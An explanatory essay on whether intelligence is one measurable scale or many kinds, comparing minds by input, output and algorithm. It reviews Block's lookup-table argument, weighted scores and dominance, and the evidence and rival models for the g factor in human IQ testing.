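# Intelligence as many types or one scale: comparing minds by their inputs, outputs and algorithms

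## What it means to compare minds by input, output and algorithm

Most definitions describe intelligence as the capacity to reach goals by using information. Researchers disagree about whether it can be measured on a single scale. One view holds that a single number captures most of what matters about a mind, such as an IQ score for a person, an index of test results for an AI system, or the value of a formula that covers every possible agent. If so, all minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. The opposing view holds that minds differ in the information they receive, in what they can do, and in the procedures that connect the two, and that no single number can rank them on all of these at once. On that view, a bat is neither more nor less intelligent than a chess program, because the two are good at different things.

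Psychologists have argued for more than a century, in connection with IQ tests, about whether intelligence is one scale or many types. Biologists face the same question when they compare species, as do AI researchers whenever someone asks whether a machine is smarter than a person.

An *input* is information a mind receives. An *output* is something a mind can do to the world, such as moving, speaking or writing text. An *algorithm* is the procedure that turns inputs and stored information into outputs, and it includes how the mind learns. Each of the three has a type, a speed and a location, so two minds can differ in nine ways.

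| | Type | Speed | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | A bat hears the echoes of its own calls | People read slowly; AI systems take in vast amounts of text | A big brown bat picks up echoes from below as well as from ahead |
| **Output** | A chess program produces moves; a self-driving car steers | Stephen Hawking produced speech slowly, through a machine | One program controls several unconnected robots |
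| **Algorithm** | A leech's brain passes signals one way, from sense to movement; an insect's brain also feeds results back into itself | The same program runs with a pause of one nanosecond after each step, or of two | Each of an octopus's eight arms has its own nerve supply |

The grid arranges claims that several authors have made separately. Klee, in *Can an AI ever be as intelligent as a bat?*, comes closest to its three-part core, defining intelligence as "the ability to receive, interpret, and act on data from the outside". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, sorted minds by design, stored knowledge and embodiment, and noted that just slowing a program down, or giving it more sensors and manipulators, can produce endlessly many new designs. The idea that location matters comes mostly from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose list Yampolskiy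 reprints. Goertzel distinguished minds with one body, minds that control several disconnected bodies, and minds whose number of bodies changes.

The remaining cells draw on other authors. The contrast between leeches and insects comes from The Conversation's *All animal intelligence was shaped by just 5 leaps in brain evolution*. The octopus example comes from the primatologist Frans de Waal, whom Freethought Blogs' *On the absurdity of g* (2016) quotes to argue against the idea of a single dimension. The readers, the chess program and the car come from *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026). The car can't submit a chess move even if someone holds a chessboard up to its camera.

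Stephen Hawking's case shows why input, output and algorithm need to be compared separately. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) points out that Hawking could hear normally but had lost the power of speech, and relied on speech-generating equipment and on assistants who followed his facial cues. A conventional intelligence test would have marked him down severely for his slow output, and his low score would have wrongly suggested a weak mind.

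Speeds in different rows can also be combined into a single measure. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defines an "embodiment factor" as the ratio between an entity's ability to communicate information and its ability to compute it, and argues that this ratio is the fundamental difference between human and machine intelligence. People can think far more than they can communicate. The cells can also affect each other. A bat calls faster as it closes in on a moth, so the speed of its output sets the speed of its input.

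### Same behaviour, different insides

Klee uses a simple example to show why the algorithm needs its own row alongside input and output. A person with the ears and voice of a bat still could not fly through a forest in the dark, and probably would not make it out of the cave, because they could not interpret what they heard. This case is uncontroversial because the difference shows up in what the person and the bat can do. The harder case is two systems that do exactly the same things.

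The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) constructs such a case from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through them all and lists every string that reads as a conversation in which one party talks sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds a string that begins with all three sentences so far and types its fourth. The machine can answer anything sensibly for an hour, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever remark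 in advance.

Block's conclusion, which he calls psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Block also imagines Martians who trade with humans and write for human journals, but turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms. Calling them stupid for that would be chauvinism. Psychologism allows for such minds, because it requires only that at least one kind of processing, such as looking up stored answers, doesn't count as intelligent.

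Behaviourists reply that only performance counts. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, thought that a robot that behaved in just the ways essential to a speaker of a language would deserve as much credit for knowing it as a person would, however different its insides. On this view, Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". Block answers with a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius until people learn that Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Most people then take back their judgement of Jones's intelligence, and they were using the word in its ordinary sense all along. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour. That would let a behaviourist agree with Block about the machine and still ignore its internal workings.

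Another objection to Block's machine is its size. Block uses an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of a hundred sentences then gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence *is*. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid such explosions of search. But adding that requirement to the definition of intelligence puts a condition on how the machine works inside, as Block argues a definition must.

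This seems right as philosophy, but the size objection still helps the behaviourist when comparing actual minds. No real system can store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so one that copes with long, open-ended talk must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, and good performance is decent evidence of that. But a table of answers is quite feasible for a short test with predictable questions.

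The algorithm also helps predict how a system will perform outside the test, so even someone who cares only about performance has a reason to compare algorithms. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image classifiers, programs that label pictures. These agree with people on a huge range of images but mislabel pictures that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to features that people cannot see. The classifiers had been using a different algorithm from ours all along, but their outputs on ordinary photographs did not reveal it.

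### What a single number requires

A *profile* is a list of separate scores, one for each ability or feature of a mind. To get from a profile to a single number, someone has to decide how much each entry counts. The usual recipe is a weighted sum. With three scores x₁, x₂ and x₃ and positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the total is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

Take three imaginary minds, with marks out of ten on three abilities.

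| Mind | Profile | Total, equal weights | Total, first weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 2, 5) | 16 | 25 |
| B | (4, 8, 5) | 17 | 21 |
| C | (9, 9, 6) | 24 | 33 |

With equal weights, B leads A by one point. Doubling the first weight puts A ahead by four, though neither mind has changed. A's total minus B's is 5w₁ − 6w₂ (the third ability drops out because the two tie on it), so A leads whenever the first weight is more than 1.2 times the second.

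Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on the units used to score each ability. If the tester had marked the first ability out of twenty instead of ten, A's 9 would become 18, B's 4 would become 8, and A would now win by 25 to 21.

Abilities are *commensurable* if they can be put on a common scale without an arbitrary choice of weights. Money comes close to providing such a scale for possessions. Windows on Theory (2023), a blog post on how to measure intelligence, observes that dollars measure wealth fairly well within one place and time, less well across countries or periods, and leave out things like social connections. Money can serve as a scale because people trade possessions such as houses and cars, and the prices supply the weights. People don't trade abilities such as echolocation and spelling for one another, so there are no prices to supply weights for them.

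Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the search for the right weights is hopeless. One could classify cognitive tasks, weight them, test a system on each and combine the results. One way of doing this, "Model X", might give the system an intelligence level of 3.56, but they argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

That last step is partly an empirical matter, because two sets of weights give very different rankings only when abilities are not closely correlated. If every mind that is good at the first task is also good at the second and third, almost any positive weights give almost the same ranking, so the choice of weights, though still arbitrary, matters little. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they write that a linear scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. Defenders of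 IQ rely heavily on the finding that, among people, the correlations are all positive.

Competition could also supply a scale. The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* imagines social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each scored from 0 to 100, and gives every combination of scores, such as (0, 42, 98), a "power level" that compares it with the others. A being with a very low score on one of the three would lose out to a more general rival. This is a good way to rank minds, but it ranks them by who wins, so the order may change if the contest does, for example by moving underwater.

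Mind C ranks above A and B under any positive weights, because its lead is 7w₂ + w₃ over A and 5w₁ + w₂ + w₃ over B. C *dominates* the other two, meaning that it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Someone can therefore believe that intelligence has many dimensions, reject the single scale, and still believe that one mind dominates another.

One mind dominates another if it scores higher on every ability, which tends to become less likely as more abilities are compared. If scores on different abilities were unrelated and ties never happened, one of two randomly chosen minds would dominate the other with probability 2/2ⁿ, where n is the number of abilities. That is one chance in four for three abilities and one in 512 for ten. Positive correlations between abilities raise the probability, but a single extra ability can still end dominance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel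 mention dodging softballs while hovering in place as something no human can do. A human who outscored a hummingbird on every other ability would no longer dominate it if that one were added. Comparing minds by dominance therefore avoids the need to weight abilities, but it still requires deciding which abilities to include.

### The space of possible minds

The idea that minds occupy a space rather than a line goes back at least to "The structure of the space of possible minds", a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Aaron Sloman, which the science writer Philip Ball quotes at length in *The Book of Minds* (2022). Sloman expected the space to be richly structured, "not one-dimensional, like a spectrum, not any kind of continuum", with many extremes and sharp breaks. He argued that researchers should stop looking for a single boundary between things with and without minds. They should first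 classify what different systems can do, including internal acts such as recognising a face, and then explain what makes each ability possible.

In later work, Sloman added a "niche space" alongside the space of designs. Each point in it is a set of requirements that a design might have to meet. No design is right independent of a niche, and comparing designs for a given niche usually reveals trade-offs along several dimensions rather than a yes or no answer. In the worked example, the weights could come from a niche, so life in a dark cave would put a high weight on echolocation.

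Yampolskiy took up Sloman's project thirty years later and gave it a mathematical form. If all minds are software, each mind is a string of binary digits, and each string represents a whole number, so the set of minds is countable. It is also infinite, because a mind whose favourite number is N can be copied and the copy's favourite number changed to N+1, and this can be repeated without end. The numbering does not rank minds, because a mind's number encodes its program and has no bearing on how well the program performs. The proof of infinity counts two minds as different if they differ in one fact, but a million minds with different favourite numbers could all get the same marks on every test. The proof therefore does not establish the kind of variety that matters for comparing minds.

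A better source for it is Ivan Havel's "intelligence space", which Yampolskiy quotes. Havel gives each ability its own axis, which can have a measured scale, only an order from weaker to stronger, or only a yes or no. Dominance requires only an order, so it still makes sense on axes without the measured scales that a weighted sum requires.

Some differences between minds can't be ranked. Sloman's list of properties, which also appears in Yampolskiy, includes serial or parallel, moving or stationary, and continuous or discrete, and neither option in any of these pairs is better. The same is true of much of the nine-cell grid, where hearing echoes doesn't rank above seeing light, nor being located in eight arms above being located in one skull. The grid describes how minds differ, but comparing how good they are requires choosing tasks and measuring performance on them, and every objection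 about weights and lists applies to that choice.

Most maps of the space of possible minds have skipped this step. *Mapping Intelligence* compares two of them. One is a figurative map by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, which places a wide range of systems by how humanlike and how conscious they are. The other plots test results for several species of ape on physical and social tasks, and is precise but covers only apes. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, extended the space to extraterrestrial intelligence and to kinds of life that could have evolved but never did, for which there are no data. Ball (2026), in a work also titled *The Space of Possible Minds*, was still urging researchers to stop treating the human mind as the standard for all others.

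### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls the two sides *realists* and *pluralists*. Realists claim that a single universal computational process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. They hold that intelligence consists of several processes with no common measure, each of which makes sense only in the setting where it developed, so that ranking across systems is impossible or meaningless.

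| Realist assumption | Pluralist assumption |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic universality: the same mathematical principles govern intelligence everywhere | Algorithmic diversity: different species use different algorithms, and perhaps members of one species do too |
| Single optimality: a best algorithm exists, and real minds come more or less close to it | Multiple equilibria: many designs are good, each in its own niche |
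| Variance through implementation: brains and neural networks pursue the same abstract objective by different means | Emergence: intelligence arises from the dealings of an agent with its environment |
| Reducibility: advanced intelligence breaks down into component features | Irreducibility: only the whole of agent, body and environment explains it |
| Commensurability: one dimension, or a few, can compare all forms | Incommensurability: some forms are too alien to each other for comparison |

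Oldenburg and colleagues cite a score proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter as an example of commensurability. The score is meant for all possible agents, and it adds up an agent's success across environments, with each environment given a weight.

Their best illustration of the quarrel is the desert ant. It finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled, a method that would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. Pluralists conclude that there is no universal best algorithm. Realists answer that the ant and the human navigator are both approximating one abstract thing, optimal path planning under uncertainty, in different surroundings. Pluralists then deny that "path planning" exists as a problem apart from the analyst who describes it. (The paper has them say at this point that the ants merely follow chemical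 gradients, which sits badly with its own account of the ants a few lines earlier.)

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of full pluralism. If any strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists talk instead about properties such as efficiency or danger to other agents, which depend on the particular creatures and settings involved.

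The realist view also includes more claims than the single-number view requires, because whether minds share one process is a separate question from whether they fit on one scale. A number can summarise a group of minds well even if each uses a different algorithm, as long as their abilities rise and fall together. Minds that share an algorithm may still not fit on one scale if they run it with different senses and bodies. Oldenburg and colleagues treat the positions as ends of a continuum, and say that someone might believe in a universal process but test each domain separately because no universal measure is feasible yet.

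Comparing minds by input, output and algorithm belongs in the middle of that continuum. The paper's rubric places it under qualified comparisons of the form "more intelligent at task T". It agrees with the pluralists that there are many types of intelligence and no privileged weights, but it holds that some comparisons across systems are meaningful. For example, if we lead a desert ant and a person without instruments away from home by a winding route over featureless ground, we can measure how far from home each ends up after trying to return. We can then tell which got closer without settling whether they were solving "the same problem" in some deeper sense.

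## IQ tests and the g factor in humans

The strongest evidence for a single scale comes from people, because those who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic, to put puzzles together quickly and to repeat long strings of digits. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively in a population, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores move in perfect step, and 0 means that neither set helps to predict the other. In a Scottish sample that took the eleven parts of a standard adult IQ test, all 55 correlations between parts were positive, ranging from 0.14 between repeating digits and assembling objects to 0.72 between vocabulary and general knowledge.

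An IQ score is a total of a person's scores on the parts of a test, rescaled so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. Test designers have to choose how much weight to give each part, but when comparing people, the choice matters much less than it could.

### Spearman's schoolboys

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared boys' examination results at a preparatory school with how finely they could tell two notes apart and how good they were at music, abilities that few people thought of as intellectual. He adjusted the class order for age, since older boys ranked higher. For pitch he kept only the 22 boys out of 33 who took music lessons, so that differences in practice would not distort the result.

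| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classics** | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| **French** | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| **English** | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| **Maths** | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| **Pitch** | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| **Music** | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

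Every correlation is positive. Surprisingly, musical ability correlated more strongly with mathematics (0.51) than with telling notes apart (0.40). Spearman also noticed that the correlations shrink fairly steadily towards the right and the bottom of the table, an arrangement he called a hierarchy. To explain it, he proposed that all six scores depend on one general ability, and that each also depends on something specific to its own subject. A test's *loading* is its correlation with the general ability. If Spearman's explanation is right, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72.

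If this theory is right, any two columns of the table should stay in proportion, because moving from one to the other only swaps one loading for another. The Classics figure is 1.16 times the French figure for English, 1.04 times for maths, 1.02 times for pitch and 1.11 times for music. These ratios are close to constant, given how few boys there were.

Spearman drew a stronger conclusion than his data supported. At a village school he had three rankings of 24 children's intelligence and three tests of their senses, and the two groups of measures correlated at only 0.38. To correct for measurement error, he divided this correlation by √(0.55 × 0.25), where 0.55 is how well the intelligence rankings agreed with one another and 0.25 is how well the sensory tests did. The result was slightly above 1. After averaging it with the result of a second method, he concluded that the common element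 in the senses and the common element in intelligence were the same. No true correlation can exceed 1, so the figure mostly shows how unstable the correction is with so few children.

The theory that each test measures one general ability plus one ability specific to that test proved wrong. Spearman saw that two Latin papers shared something that two French papers lacked. Larger studies found many more correlations between tests that general ability did not explain, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Most psychologists now use a hierarchy, with narrow skills at the bottom, broader abilities such as verbal and spatial ability above them, and a general factor, written *g*, at the top. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations between scores on different mental tests, has been replicated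 across many populations and sets of tests.

### How to extract a factor

The *g factor* is the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among mental tests. Its simplest approximation is the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variance among the people tested. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average.

Take three tests that all correlate at 0.5, and rescale each so that its variance is 1. The total variance is 3. The three tests are interchangeable, so the best weights are equal. Adding the scores gives a sum with a variance of

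3 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 6,

where the 6 in the second term counts each of the three pairs twice. Larger weights would inflate the variance for free, so the method requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1. Each weight is therefore 1/√3, which divides the variance by 3 and leaves 2. The first principal component thus accounts for 2 of the 3 units, or 67 percent. The remaining third describes ways in which people do better on one test than on another.

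For n tests that all correlate at r, the same steps give a share of

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

When ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component explains 55 percent of the variance. This share falls as more tests are added, even if the correlations stay the same. With three uncorrelated tests, it is still 33 percent, so the share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests were used.

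Factor analysis avoids most of this problem by counting only the variance that tests have in common. In the example, each pair of loadings must multiply to 0.5, so each loading is 0.71 and the factor accounts for 0.71², or 50 percent, of the variance in each test. Real IQ tests give similar results. In the Scottish sample, the loadings ranged from 0.48 to 0.83 and g accounted for 48 percent of the variance. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) gives 40 to 50 percent as the typical figure for humans, and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives 40 to 60. Shalizi puts it closer to a third. The figure depends on which tests people take and how the analyst extracts the factor.

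A better argument for a single number than the share of variance it explains is that different tests can rank people in nearly the same order. Suppose two IQ tests have no questions or abilities in common, each has ten parts with a variance of 1, and every part correlates at 0.5 with every other part in both tests. The covariance between the two totals is 100 × 0.5 = 50, and the variance of each total is 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55, so the totals correlate at 50/55, or 0.91. *Just One g* (2004), by Wendy Johnson and colleagues, reported a similar result for 436 adults who took three separate sets of tests. The g factors from the three sets correlated at 0.99 or more. Among people, then, the arbitrary choice of what to include makes surprisingly little difference, provided that the list is long and varied.

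If g accounts for 48 percent of the variance in scores on the separate parts of an IQ test, the scores of someone whose g is exactly average will still vary considerably from part to part. They will spread around 100 with a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with 15 for people in general. Some of this variation is measurement error, and the rest reflects real strengths and weaknesses.

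Suppose that ten tests all correlate at 0.5 and that scores follow a bell curve. If we subtract one random person's scores from another's, the ten differences also correlate at 0.5. They behave as if we had drawn eleven independent random numbers from the same bell curve and subtracted the eleventh from each of the other ten. All ten differences are positive only if the eleventh number is the smallest, which happens one time in eleven. Either person might be the one ahead, so the probability that one dominates the other by scoring higher on every test is 2/11, or about 18 percent, compared with one in 512 for ten unrelated abilities. The common factor makes dominance far more frequent, but in more than four pairs out of five, each person still beats the other on at least one test.

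### What IQ predicts

IQ predicts school results better than it predicts most other things. In 2015, Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples totalling more than 100,000 pupils and found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence tests and school grades, after correcting for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow range of ability. In 2007, Ian Deary and colleagues analysed data on about 70,000 English children who took ability tests at 11 and public examinations at 16. The children's g at 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor in their examination results, and accounted for 59 percent of the variance in mathematics results but only 18 percent in art and design.

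Estimates of how well general mental ability predicts job performance have dropped sharply. For two decades the standard figure was a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Researchers can only measure the job performance of applicants who were hired. Those applicants' test scores cover a narrower range than the scores of all applicants, which lowers the observed correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier reviews had adjusted too much, and put the figure at 0.31. A later analysis by Sackett's group, which used only studies from this century, arrived at 0.22. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance in job performance that general mental ability accounts for, and this has fallen from about 26 percent to about 5. The correlation with income is also modest, at around 0.2 in a 2007 review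 by Tarmo Strenze.

Part of the correlation between IQ and education comes from the effect of schooling on IQ. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found in 2018 that an extra year of schooling raises IQ by roughly one to five points. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) firmly supports g but adds that specific abilities improve long-term forecasts beyond what general intelligence can do alone. A school that wants to predict who will finish may need only the total score, but one that wants to predict who will take up engineering should also look at the profile of specific abilities.

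### Seven abilities or eight intelligences

Factor analysis alone does not settle how many abilities there are, because the same correlations can fit either one large factor with several small ones below it or several correlated factors of similar size. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, favored several factors. He proposed seven primary mental abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. At first he treated them as independent, but people who scored high on one tended to score high on the others, so he gave up the requirement of independence. In *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (Thurstone and Thurstone, 1941), an analysis of sixty tests, he and Thelma Gwinn Thurstone discussed a possible general factor among the primary abilities themselves. Thurstone's abilities can therefore be placed below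 g, and most later hierarchies include similar ones.

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, made a more radical break in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He mostly set test correlations aside and looked at which abilities brain damage can destroy while leaving others intact, at prodigies, and at the skills that different cultures value. He proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, naturalistic intelligence (recognising and classifying things in nature). He held that all eight were largely independent.

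In *Beyond g* (2006), Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested Gardner's theory of eight intelligences by giving 200 adults two tests for each one. If Gardner was right, the two tests in a pair should correlate well with each other and only weakly with the rest. Instead, the linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all loaded substantially on a single g factor. The loadings were lower for tests that relied on movement, musical hearing or self-knowledge.

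Gardner replied that the study had missed the core of his theory. He argued that most of its tests were the usual short-answer kind, which draw on language and logic whatever they are supposed to measure, so it was no surprise that they correlated. A fair test of interpersonal intelligence would involve observing someone deal with actual people. His complaint about the tests is reasonable, but his claim of independence has little support until someone builds fairer tests and shows that the correlations vanish. The results do suggest that g weakens where the type of input or output changes. The bodily tests, which measured movement while most of the others measured answers to questions, were among those that fitted the common factor worst. Spearman's figures show a similar pattern. After his corrections, classics correlated with general intelligence at 0.99, music at 0.70 and judging weights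 by hand at 0.44.

### Thomson's dice

Even a perfect positive manifold would not show what causes it. Godfrey Thomson's *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916) used dice to show that Spearman's pattern does not require a general ability. If you throw a handful of dice, write down the total, then rethrow half of them and write down the new total, the two totals will correlate at 0.5 over many repetitions, because they share half their dice.

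The dice could instead be a large pool of small, independent mental abilities, with each test drawing on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about a quarter of the pool, which is half of what each test uses, so they correlate at 0.5. Three such tests give the table in the worked example, with a first principal component that accounts for 67 percent of the variance. With ten tests, the correlations are still 0.5, even though only about one ability in 1,024 is common to all ten.

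Spearman's method would find a g here, and it would be the sum of a person's small abilities. This total correlates with each test at √0.5, or 0.71, the same loading as before, and once we account for it, no correlation between the tests remains. But the total only counts how many of the small abilities work well, and isn't itself an ability that a person uses to solve problems. Two people with the same total can have quite different abilities.

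Thomson showed that test scores can appear to have a general factor when they don't. He invented ten tests that depended on 145 factors, of which 109 affected only one test each and none was shared by more than five. He and his students then threw 5,220 dice to produce marks for an imaginary class of 36 boys, and the marks passed Spearman's criterion for a general factor. Thomson calculated that distinguishing the pattern of correlations in his tests from one produced by a real general factor would require data from more than a thousand pupils.

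Thomson called the question of whether general ability was a fiction "entirely open". He was not hostile to testing. In *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, Thomson (1951) credits a scholarship he won at thirteen with changing his life and says he wanted to make such selection fairer. His research group in Edinburgh distributed over a million tests in one year, according to *An intelligent Scotland*.

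Shalizi repeated the exercise by computer with 2,766 independent abilities, eleven tests and 1,000 simulated people. Only three abilities were common to all eleven tests, yet a single factor accounted for 48 percent of the variance in that run and an average of 29 percent over a thousand repeats. Shalizi also points out that whenever all the correlations are positive, the algebra guarantees a general factor with positive loadings. Finding one therefore adds no evidence for a general ability beyond the correlations themselves. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply on a pseudonymous blog, argues that Shalizi left out the best evidence for g. That complaint is partly fair if the evidence is the agreement between independently built sets of tests, but large random samples from one pool of abilities would also agree with each other.

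Real IQ tests fail the statistical check for a single factor that Shalizi's simulated tests passed, so the pure version of Thomson's model makes people too one-dimensional. Gavan Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, also argues that the model only restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point. This is nearly right mathematically, since the total in Thomson's model behaves just like g, but the two theories describe different brains, one with a single important quantity and the other with thousands of small ones.

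### Abilities that help each other grow

Another explanation is that abilities start out unrelated in childhood and become correlated because each helps the others develop. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed this in 2006 in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. For example, better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, which in turn make better use of memory. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where a lake can have clear water, many fish and many plants at once without a single factor causing all three.

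In their model, which they call *mutualism*, each mental process i grows until it levels off at

xᵢ = Kᵢ + M × (the sum of all the other x's).

Here Kᵢ is the level the process would reach alone, and M is how strongly each of the others helps it. The simulation had 16 processes, an average K of 3 and M set to 0.05. The K values were independent, so a simulated child with a high K for memory was no more likely to have a high K for language.

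According to the equations, the help raises a child's average level to four times the average of the K's and shrinks the gaps between that child's own processes by about 5 percent. Some children have a slightly higher average K by luck, and growth multiplies that small lead by four but leaves their individual strengths and weaknesses about the same. As a result, all the processes correlate with one another at about 0.5 across the population. A single-factor model fitted the data from 1,000 simulated people well, even though the simulation included no general factor. If processes of the same kind help each other more than they help the rest, the model also produces the broad abilities that real tests show. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) argues more generally that a network of variables that affect one another tends to produce data that look as if they came from a hidden common cause.

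*Process overlap theory*, which the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway put forward in 2016, updates Thomson instead. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes it as a sampling model with two kinds of process, general ones that control attention and more specialised ones. Nearly every test draws on some of the attention processes, and each kind of test also draws on its own specialised ones. The attention processes act as a bottleneck, so someone who loses track of the steps in a spatial puzzle will fail it however good their spatial imagination is. On this theory, g results from the overlap, much as a price index results from prices. As *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* explains, psychologists call such a factor *formative*, whereas a *reflective* factor causes the scores.

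### What could tell the explanations apart

More tables of correlations will not settle which model is right. *Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and finds them statistically indistinguishable, although they give radically different pictures of the brain. Mutualism also implies the same correlations as a single factor if all processes help each other equally. Shalizi's notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggest that the shape of the data might distinguish the models. With fewer factors than tests, people's error-free scores have to lie on a flat surface inside the space of possible scores, and with thousands of abilities they don't. However, measurement error blurs the surface, and the idea is still only a suggestion.

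Tests that each measured strictly one thing could in principle show whether the correlations come from ingredients the tests share or from mutualism. Correlations caused by shared ingredients should disappear with such tests, but under mutualism they should remain, because the abilities themselves have become correlated. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes, however, that nobody seems able to make such a test.

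The effects of brain damage count against simple sampling. If each test drew on a large random share of the brain's processes, an injury should lower scores on nearly everything, but some injuries remove one ability and spare the rest. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck made this objection and two others. One is that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g. The other is that some tests that seem to have nothing in common correlate strongly, while two similar tests, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly. Mutualism can accommodate all three findings, because two abilities can help each other grow in childhood without sharing any brain processes in adulthood.

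The most promising evidence comes from following people over time. If a general ability drives growth, the other abilities should improve together, whereas mutualism predicts that strength in one speeds up later gains in another. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice and reported in 2017 that those with larger vocabularies later gained more in reasoning, and that those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted the data better than a model in which g drives growth. But the study covered only two abilities, in people well past early childhood, so it does not settle the matter.

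Van der Maas and colleagues also say that their theory would be wrong if a single measurable quantity, such as the speed of nerve signals, correlated perfectly with g, if infants showed a strong g factor, or if infant scores predicted adult intelligence well. So far researchers have found many modest correlates of g and no single cause, and scores in the first three years of life predict adult IQ very poorly. This evidence favours the explanations without a general ability, but not decisively, since infant tests may just be bad at measuring whatever matters later. Van der Maas and colleagues think a full account may need some of all three explanations.

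### Why one number suits people

Someone who compares minds by input, output and algorithm can accept nearly all of this. People have almost the same senses, the same hands and voices, and brains with the same basic structure, so they fall in nearly the same place on most of the nine features in the grid. They differ mainly in how well these shared parts work. One number can therefore summarise much of the difference between people, whether it reflects a general ability, the number of small abilities a person has, or abilities that helped each other develop.

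The statistics depend on this similarity. A correlation measures how two things vary together, so a feature that everyone shares has no effect on it. Suppose an IQ test included a section on catching moths in the dark by listening for echoes. Nearly everyone would score zero, the section would correlate with nothing, and the test's makers would drop it. g therefore doesn't reflect what all people have in common or what none of them can do. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* makes the related criticism that the theory of general intelligence treats a pattern found by comparing people as an ability inside each person.

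IQ tests work worst for people whose inputs or outputs differ a lot from the usual ones, such as Stephen Hawking. Testers change the format for such people, thereby conceding that a score compares minds fairly only if their inputs and outputs are alike.

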